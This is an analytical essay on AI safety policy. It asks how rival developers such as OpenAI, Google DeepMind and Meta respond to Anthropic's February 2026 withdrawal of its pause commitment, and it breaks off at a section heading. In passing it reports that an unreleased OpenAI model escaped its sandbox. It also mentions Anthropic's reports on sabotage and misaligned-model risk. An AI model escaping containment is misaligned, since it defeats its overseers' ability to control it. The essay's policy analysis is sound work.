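# How rival AI developers respond when one withdraws from a voluntary safety commitment

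## Voluntary safety commitments and the withdrawal of February 2026

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and most of them have published policies that limit the risks they will take in developing them. They began writing these policies before any law required them, and a company can withdraw a commitment it made voluntarily. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed from its safety policy a promise to stop training or releasing new models if its safeguards were not ready for them.

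How much Anthropic's withdrawal matters depends partly on how competitors such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI respond. If they take it as permission to drop their own commitments, the damage will be greater than anything Anthropic does by itself. If they carry on as before, the effect is limited to Anthropic's own conduct. The rivals' share of the danger could also shrink, either because they become more careful or because a faster Anthropic takes business from them. In that case, the commitment had been achieving less than it appeared to. The rivals' response therefore bears on whether commitments by single companies are worth asking for at all.

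### Safety frameworks and pause commitments

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Its *safety framework* is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, and Anthropic put the first framework into effect in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

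Most of the frameworks use conditional rules. The developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. It then tests new models, and if one reaches the threshold, the developer must have stronger safeguards. Some safeguards restrict what users can get out of the model. Others protect its weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run without restrictions.

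A *pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or releasing models until their safeguards are ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight; Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. The wording varies considerably. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the danger. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, and for "Critical" capability it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's rivals had therefore made similar promises, which they could keep, strengthen or drop.

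Under these voluntary commitments, the company writes the terms, judges its own compliance and can change the text. Under the last version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) before the withdrawal, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect, but nobody outside the company could veto it.

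The main thing holding a company to such a promise is the risk of embarrassment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the pause commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. They add that an actual pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

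### What the law now requires

Governments have since made part of this practice mandatory. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. Under the provision, which METR reproduces in part, the developer must describe how it approaches several matters, including how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund mention that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

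When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it grouped New York's RAISE Act with SB 53 and the European rules as measures that begin to require developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A Code of Practice details the relevant duties under the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code must define measurable tiers of systemic risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities.

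SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and makes multiple tiers optional. A framework can satisfy that wording without containing a pause commitment. The duty to comply with a published framework gives its promises some legal force while they remain in place, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less in any document the law covers.

Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It describes the policy as a voluntary text that may serve some regulatory requirements but concentrates on the measures it considers most central. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz relays a charge by Nathan Calvin that the compliance document is the weaker of the two and contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses only internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*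 (2026), Mowshowitz himself describes one submission for the law and a different one "for real". On either Anthropic's account or its critics', most of the commitments it changed in February 2026 exceeded the legal minimum, and a company is free to reverse such commitments.

### Cancelling, weakening, lapse and breach

A commitment can stop working in several ways, and Anthropic's own record supplies examples of most of them.

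A company *cancels* a commitment by removing it. In March 2025 Anthropic cancelled a promise from its first policy to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It had come to think the promise added needless complexity. A company *weakens* a commitment by keeping it but requiring less of itself. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

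A *lapse* is the end of a commitment under its own terms, because a date passes or a condition no longer holds. For example, one duty in version 3.0 binds Anthropic only as long as it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Such a duty can end without an announcement, and outsiders may never learn of it.

A *breach* is a failure to do what a commitment still requires. Anthropic's version history for the policy (2026) lists several breaches from the policy's first year. The company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. In the next version, it lengthened the testing interval to six months, so in this case a breach led to a weaker commitment.

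*Withdrawal* means publicly cancelling or weakening a voluntary commitment, as distinct from breaking one that still stands. Rivals can see a withdrawal on the day it happens, but they may learn of a breach late or never. They are unlikely to respond to a breach they haven't noticed, and any response would be hard to measure.

By this definition, the events of February 2026 were a withdrawal, though some consider that word too mild. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had already addressed this objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always included language about rivals who did not adhere to similar commitments, but he granted that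 readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself irrevocably. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. Anthropic could have followed its own amendment procedure and still let people down. For studying how rivals react, the date and public text of the change matter more than how it is judged.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. It addressed catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered models with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, which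 showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable for it to be of much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

Each level required safeguards. Under the pause commitment, Anthropic would pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for that level. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressed to a British government initiative.

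Anthropic's promise to pause was firmer than Karnofsky's description of it as "implied" suggests. The early texts give his description some support, since Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement that the ASL system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in the case described. But in the policy of the same month, Anthropic also plainly committed to pausing training before a model's capabilities outstripped the measures for containing it. The 2025 version was equally direct about training.

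Under the 2023 text, Anthropic also measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Claude acceptable. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". According to Williams and Freund, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence.

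The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) was still presented as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But its exception was much broader, and no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could now lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would add little to the risk. The company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government to act. This provision, which remained in a footnote until 2026, is an early *competitor clause*, a provision that makes a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do.

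By May 2025 the policy described in detail what a pause would involve. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. It would also compare any new model in the early stage of training with the one that had triggered the requirement. If the new model was as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions rarely.

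The same version also required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. ASL-4 security means protecting the model's weights against theft by states, and Williams and Freund equate it with Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic never spelled the standard out, so the obligation had a clear aim but few specific requirements.

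### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), citing a collective action problem among developers. A table in the new version lists the company's own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other developers do. It will promote the recommendations but declined to commit to following them unilaterally.

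Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, though it is still prepared to delay it in certain situations that depend on its position relative to competitors. It also no longer commits to meeting Security Level 4 on its own. That level is now a recommendation, which Anthropic thinks frontier developers in general will probably need to meet.

Anthropic also dropped a less well-known commitment. Its old policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. The requirement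 was therefore close to taking effect when Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. However, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and crossing the old threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, since the security it required was already in place.

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025. These include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons), controls on who may bypass the classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security for the model weights. Williams and Freund stress that the company lowered none of its current safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. Anthropic also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer,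 the channel for anonymous staff complaints, and the roughly annual outside check on procedure.

The first of two instruments Anthropic added is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers all publicly released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and in it the company must explain why it believes the benefits justify the dangers. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models make the danger largely unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, a very demanding standard, and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Anthropic does publish these reports, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its arguments about misaligned models in high-stakes settings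 as eight numbered claims, with a section on what those arguments may have missed.

The other addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on and explicitly declines to call hard commitments. One goal from February was to build an internal method that would match the combined efforts of outside bug bounty participants at finding ways around Anthropic's weapons classifiers. The company ran the comparison itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

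Williams and Freund make roughly the same complaint about the new arrangements as a whole, which they say leave Anthropic "grading its own homework". They still ended up with a more favourable view than they started with, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise that the company would not have kept. That preference is reasonable, but it assumes that Anthropic would have broken the promise.

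### Later revisions and the pause of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. None of the revisions restored the pause commitment.

In version 3.1 of its policy, dated 2 April, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even when the policy did not require it. The company accurately described this as clarifying a freedom it already had, since the wording does not commit it to pause. Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as whether a model could substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

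Version 3.4, of 8 July, is the latest of the series. Anthropic must now disclose in general terms when it has removed material from a public Risk Report, but it can limit the complete report to 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. The new version also makes one route to the automated research threshold harder to meet. AI progress must now be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress observed before AI contributed much to the work, rather than twice as fast as it would have been without AI tools. The same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, and that definition governs both compulsory outside review and the remaining duties to delay, so both now apply later.

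At the end of November 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company had also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei presented the training delay as a precaution and said no particular danger had prompted it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and said the company's steps were voluntary and that it hoped to formalise them over time. A framework on the pace of development may follow by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development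 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic paused nine months after it withdrew its promise to do so, which suggests that a company's commitments are not a reliable record of the risks it takes. *Risk-taking* here means choices that raise the chance of serious harm, such as faster capability research, weaker safeguards or shorter testing. Withdrawing from a commitment makes more risk-taking possible but does not guarantee it.

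### How rivals can respond, and how to measure it

When one developer withdraws, the simplest possibility is that the others carry on as before. They may already have been taking as much risk as they wanted, or they may not have believed that the developer would keep its promise.

*Imitation* means that rivals take more risk because one firm withdrew. A rival can imitate by cancelling a similar promise, or by shortening its tests or rushing a release while leaving its published policy unchanged.

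Rivals can also become more cautious, which offsets some or all of the added risk. For example, a competitor might see a chance to win over worried customers and employees, or might expect regulators to respond to the withdrawal by scrutinizing other developers too.

*Displacement* produces a similar result by a different mechanism, in which risk moves from one firm to another and the total changes little. If a company keeps a pledge that slows it down, its customers, investors and engineers may move to competitors, who can then afford to build faster, shifting risk to them. When the company withdraws the pledge, some of that business may return, and the risk with it. The reversal may be incomplete, because a rival keeps any data centres it has built and any stronger model it has trained in the meantime.

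A single number can express all of these outcomes. The *response ratio* is the change in rivals' combined contribution to risk divided by the change in the withdrawing firm's own contribution:

response ratio = change in rivals' contribution ÷ change in the withdrawing firm's contribution

Zero means that rivals did not respond. A positive value means imitation, and minus one means that they offset the added risk in full. The effect on everyone follows directly:

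change in total risk = change in the withdrawing firm's contribution × (1 + response ratio)

In a hypothetical case, a firm contributes 10 units of risk and its rivals together contribute 40, for a total of 50. The firm then withdraws a commitment, and its contribution rises to 14.

| What rivals do | Rivals' contribution afterwards | Response ratio | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing different | 40 | 0 | 54 |
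| Imitate | 42 | 0.5 | 56 |
| Offset half | 38 | −0.5 | 52 |
| Offset in full | 36 | −1 | 50 |

If the ratio is 0.5, each unit of risk that the firm adds raises total risk by one and a half units. If the ratio is below minus one, which is possible in principle, the withdrawal would make the world safer. The same arithmetic applies to the original pledge, provided that rivals react to a pledge and to its removal in equal and opposite ways. In that case, a ratio of minus one means that the pledge never reduced total risk, however faithfully the firm kept it.

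The number does not measure motive, so it can be the same for a rival that becomes more careful and a rival that merely loses customers, though a government would want to treat the two differently. The number also counts only the change that the withdrawal caused. Identifying that change usually requires a *comparison group*, meaning firms that an event did not affect and whose conduct shows what would have happened without it.

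A developer's contribution to catastrophic risk is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed scale and contributions may not simply add up. If two companies release models that give the same help to the same would-be attacker, the second release may add little to the danger.

The denominator of the ratio, the change in the company's own risk, poses a particular problem in the Anthropic case. Anthropic lowered no existing safeguard on 24 February 2026, so the immediate change in its risk was close to zero, and dividing by it gives a meaningless ratio. The calculation makes sense only for expected risk over the following years, and the size of that change is disputed. Someone who believed that Anthropic would have stopped training must count the withdrawal as a large increase in risk. Williams and Freund, who doubted it, still conclude that the change makes the release of a model with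 unacceptable risks more likely, but by less than the old wording would suggest.

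## The view that rivals take the same risks either way

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because of its competitors. It wrote in version 3.0 that the world could end up less safe if it stopped to build safeguards while they carried on without them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

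If this reasoning is right, the withdrawal should change little outside Anthropic. A promise made by one company restrains only that company. Its rivals decide how fast to train and how long to test based on their own money, customers and fears, so they would have made much the same choices in 2026 whether or not Anthropic's policy still contained a promise to pause.

This worry dates back to the beginning of safety frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early post setting out the idea, METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It also wrote that such policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer in that position continue if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

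### The argument

The case runs in four steps.

1. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company controls only part of it.
2. A company that pauses alone loses its lead, because the others go on training and releasing models.
3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
4. The company that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research, and its influence on the industry and on governments.

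In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky makes the step about losing the lead much stronger by saying how long a pause might have lasted. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would cross thresholds that called for ASL-4 security, which is meant to protect against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level in time except by pausing, "potentially for years", or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. A company can survive a delay of a few weeks, but after several years it would probably no longer be a frontier developer.

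Karnofsky also doubts that rivals would reciprocate a pause. He thinks that some companies close behind the leaders, which he declines to name, would see a competitor's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This differs from the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing ahead although both would be better off if both held back. A credible promise can help in a prisoner's dilemma, because the other side also wants mutual restraint. Karnofsky's view also differs from the policy he led, in which Anthropic blames a collective action problem. If that is the problem, rivals might slow down once they trusted each other to do the same, but trust would make no difference to the companies Karnofsky has in mind.

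One of Karnofsky's reasons doesn't depend on rivals. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have halted Anthropic's work, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. A company could want to escape that pressure even if all its competitors were careful.

### Ignoring the pledge and profiting from it

The argument for withdrawal assumes both that rivals do not respond to the pledge and that the pledge shifts risk to them. Rivals could ignore the pledge without any risk shifting to them, and the argument would then fail.

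In the earlier example, a firm's contribution rises from 10 units of risk to 14 when it withdraws. If its rivals contribute 40 either way, the pledge lowers total risk by four units, so the rivals' lack of response is no reason to drop it. The pledge would make the world less safe, as Anthropic feared, only if the rivals contributed more than 44 units while it was in force and fell back to 40 once it was gone, which is a response ratio below minus one. A smaller increase in the rivals' contribution under the pledge would reduce its benefit without making it harmful.

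Karnofsky's other beliefs make it harder to defend the claim that the pledge shifted risk to competitors. He does not believe that any frontier company would pause for a significant time because of a policy like this. If he is right, the pledge was never going to slow Anthropic much, and its rivals would have had no long pause to exploit. Williams and Freund make a coherent case for dropping the commitment by comparing three options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have invoked its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it added little to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly, which they prefer. Someone can agree with them without believing that the pledge shifted any risk to competitors.

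### How well the steps hold up

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it considered that situation likely enough to prepare for. The displacement was therefore a forecast, as there had been no long pause from which to measure it.

Total risk depends on every developer, but the value of one company's restraint varies with the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose among models and will pick the least protected one that is good enough, so one company's safeguards do little if a competitor offers an equally capable model without them. With loss of control, each developer runs a separate risk with its own model. Suppose that five developers each run an independent 2% risk of losing control. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%. If one developer stops running that risk, the chance falls to about 7.8%, and the other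 four would each have to raise their own risk to about 2.5% to cancel the gain. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

Several episodes in 2026 partly test the claim about losing the lead. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

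Both companies remained among the leading developers. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market in November, though Scripps News put its value at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. These were mild tests, however, because a company can keep using a model internally while it withholds the release, and nobody has tried a pause of several years. The claim remains plausible for the long pause Karnofsky had in mind but looks weak for short ones.

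When a leading developer stops, the next most capable one takes over, and that is not necessarily the least careful one. The contrast with Meta in the PYMNTS headline fits the idea that rivals press on regardless. But showing displacement would require evidence that Meta sped up *because* OpenAI had slowed, and Meta may have been following plans it already had.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since talked more like someone facing a collective action problem. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting, though agreement might be hard to reach. That September, days after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that developers need not wait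 for legislation (*'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Free Press Journal). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Such statements are easy to make, but they are some evidence against the view that every rival sees a pause only as a chance to get ahead.

The last step, about lost research and influence, also depends on how long the pause lasts. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it was moving people into safety work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following them from the teams that build models. A pause of years could cost the company the revenue that pays those researchers and leave them studying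 outdated models. Amodei argues that a company pulls others towards good practice more strongly when it leads, but adds in a footnote that it can still do so to some extent from behind.

Amodei's account also counts against the claim that rivals do not respond. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always then take much more interest in the practice. Many other developers also modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. A defender of the no-response view can answer that rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice. A framework takes some staff time, whereas a company could lose its place at the frontier during a long pause. That answer is reasonable, but it limits the claim to restraint that requires major sacrifices.

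### Where investors, staff and customers go

Displacement needs a mechanism, and Karnofsky names one: a lone pause would probably improve other developers' fundraising and recruiting. He offers no figures.

The little evidence on investors points the other way. When Anthropic announced its November delay, its shares rose roughly 7% at the opening of trading, according to Nolan. This is weak evidence. The delay was short, and people in the industry had spread rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which alone could have raised the price. A rise in one company's shares also doesn't show how much money its rivals could raise. At most, it suggests that investors did not treat a brief and well-explained delay as a disaster.

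There is reason to think that some staff are drawn to companies that show restraint. Amodei says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible or positive practice, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic from the same motive in the months before the delay, some of them arguing that the company had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. But safety researchers are a small and unusual part of the workforce, and an engineer who mainly wants to train the largest models might well leave a company that had stopped training them.

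Evidence about customers is the most limited, and it concerns capacity more than loyalty. Siddiqui reported that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because use of its Astra model had strained its computing power. A company in that position can't quickly take on the customers of a competitor that pauses. It could build more data centres during a long pause, but during a six-week one, most customers who wanted to switch would have nowhere better to go.

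### Whether a pause would prompt governments to act

A serious objection to calling a lone pause futile is that outsiders could infer from it that the company was worried, since a company that thought its models were safe would have little reason to give up the revenue. Williams and Freund think a pause could have spurred action on the collective action problem that Anthropic complains of. They expect a much weaker reaction to a Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and releases the model anyway. If they are right, one firm's pause could lead to laws that restrain its rivals, whatever those rivals thought of the pledge.

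Karnofsky answers that a company may spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", where it can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that paused in this position would look deluded and spur on its competitors. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, and that a company that has stopped may no longer be the leader. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in future, but he opposes promising in advance to pause as soon as a company comes to believe that its systems are dangerous.

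This treats the political climate as beyond Anthropic's influence. A commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that developers help to create political will, and wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. The objection is persuasive because few people are better placed than the head of a frontier developer to convince a government that the danger is real.

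Events since then don't settle whether pauses prompt governments to act. OpenAI slowed its training in August. After the autumn's security scares, several leading companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, Scripps News reported. That sequence fits the idea that pauses prompt government action, but OpenAI slowed down after an alarming incident, which may have prompted the agreement by itself. The agreement also relies on the companies to police themselves.

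A more sceptical reply is that a promise sends no signal if nobody expects the company to keep it, so withdrawing the promise removes no signal. Before Anthropic's withdrawal, one commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* doubted that the company would actually pause until it had sufficient safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, said after the withdrawal that he had never had any confidence in the policy. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post on the withdrawal, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

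Others believed the promise. A LessWrong commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But a few forum posts can't establish what rival executives and government officials believed, which is what matters here. The sceptical reply also applies only to the promise. If nobody expected Anthropic to stop, people would have been surprised if it had, and would have learned more from it.

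### What to expect from rivals after February 2026

Karnofsky hoped that other companies would adopt policies like version 3.0. If rivals deleted their own pause commitments, that would not count against his view, because it holds that they would never have acted on them. If the view is right, rivals' testing periods, the safeguards on their new models and the intervals between releases should show no change after 24 February 2026 beyond what their earlier plans, security incidents and new laws would explain. The response ratio should be close to zero. It would count against the view if rivals began to test for less time or released models with weaker safeguards soon afterwards, especially if their executives cited Anthropic's decision. It would also count against the view if rivals became more cautious because of the withdrawal. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon at around the same time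 makes either pattern harder to interpret.

Displacement should appear later, if at all. No pause was in force in February, so rivals had not gained customers or staff from one that Anthropic could now win back. They should lose ground only once Anthropic trains or releases a model that the old policy would have stopped, and then only relative to where they would have been if Anthropic had paused. The delays at OpenAI in August and at Anthropic in November are a more direct test. If risk shifts to rivals when one leading developer holds back, competitors should have sped up their training, or gained customers, engineers and investment, during those delays.

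## The view that a withdrawal leads rivals to weaken their own commitments

A company that copies a rival's promise to pause might later have to pause, and it can escape that obligation by copying the rival's withdrawal. So even if rivals copy only what is easy, as defenders of the no-response view say, they might still follow a withdrawal. If they do, the response ratio is positive.

### What the critics fear

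On 1 April 2026, Mowshowitz predicted that the change would "weaken the willingness of others to incur costs" and embolden people who wanted to press on regardless. He objected to the reasoning as much as to the change itself, because Anthropic had endorsed the logic of a race and treated cooperation as impossible. He also thought the broken promises would make later agreements harder to reach, among developers and between developers and governments.

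He did not want Anthropic to keep up a promise it did not intend to honour, and he thanked the company for admitting this. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company to account. Someone can therefore believe the withdrawal was the right decision for Anthropic and still expect it to make other companies worse.

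Williams and Freund, more tentatively, think other companies may lower their commitments, particularly on pausing deployment. They worry that some will use the update as an "excuse" to do so without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports or Roadmap. In their view, whether version 3.0 does more good than harm depends partly on how those companies react.

By July some critics thought the damage had already happened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Its summary attributed the charge that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" to "reviewers", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributed it to the panel. In the full text, the words come from one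 reviewer, who was writing specifically about Anthropic's retreat.

The Institute doesn't show which of the four companies retreated first, or why. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, just over three months after the withdrawal. Axios reports that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The four retreats are useful evidence of an industry-wide change, but they don't show that three of the companies retreated because of the fourth.

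The Institute makes a better argument about conditional promises, which is that if every company says strict rules need not apply when competitors lack similar ones, any one company's failure releases all the others. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 changed Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, the company started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when companies can't tell what their rivals are doing, because the old default then leaves safeguards strong and the new one leaves them weak. If every developer adopted the new default, each could wait for the others indefinitely.

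By the summer, support for a pause had likewise become conditional on rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing down, but according to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if several companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms.

The critics mostly don't distinguish between four ways a withdrawal could spread, though each would produce different evidence: competitive pressure, less damage to reputation, the loss of a shared template, and weaker expectations among lawmakers.

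### Pressure to move faster

A rival that expected Anthropic to stop at some threshold could plan on having time to test its own models without losing ground. Once Anthropic withdraws that promise, the rival has to plan for Anthropic to continue. It may shorten its tests or release a model sooner without changing its published policy.

The economic argument behind this view is familiar. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who modelled firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence. But a finding that competition favours speed across the whole race doesn't show that one company's commitment was slowing the race, or that rivals sped up after the company withdrew it.

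If this mechanism were at work, the gaps between releases would shrink after February 2026, most of all at the companies closest to Anthropic in capability, because they had the most to gain from its pause. But rivals were already in a hurry. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from 12 February, twelve days before the withdrawal, when Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that its tests of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further ones. A week after the Deep Think update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the public had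 been using a new, unannounced model for seven days. If she is right, Google was hurrying before Anthropic withdrew. A quick release in March would be evidence of imitation only if it was faster than Google's existing pace.

The mechanism also fails if rivals thought the promise was unenforceable and never expected Anthropic to pause. Some people at Anthropic did believe the promise. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", and he saw a substantial chance that they would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether that would happen, and it stood near zero by April 2026. But that was after the withdrawal, so the price can't show what rivals expected beforehand.

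### A cheaper retreat

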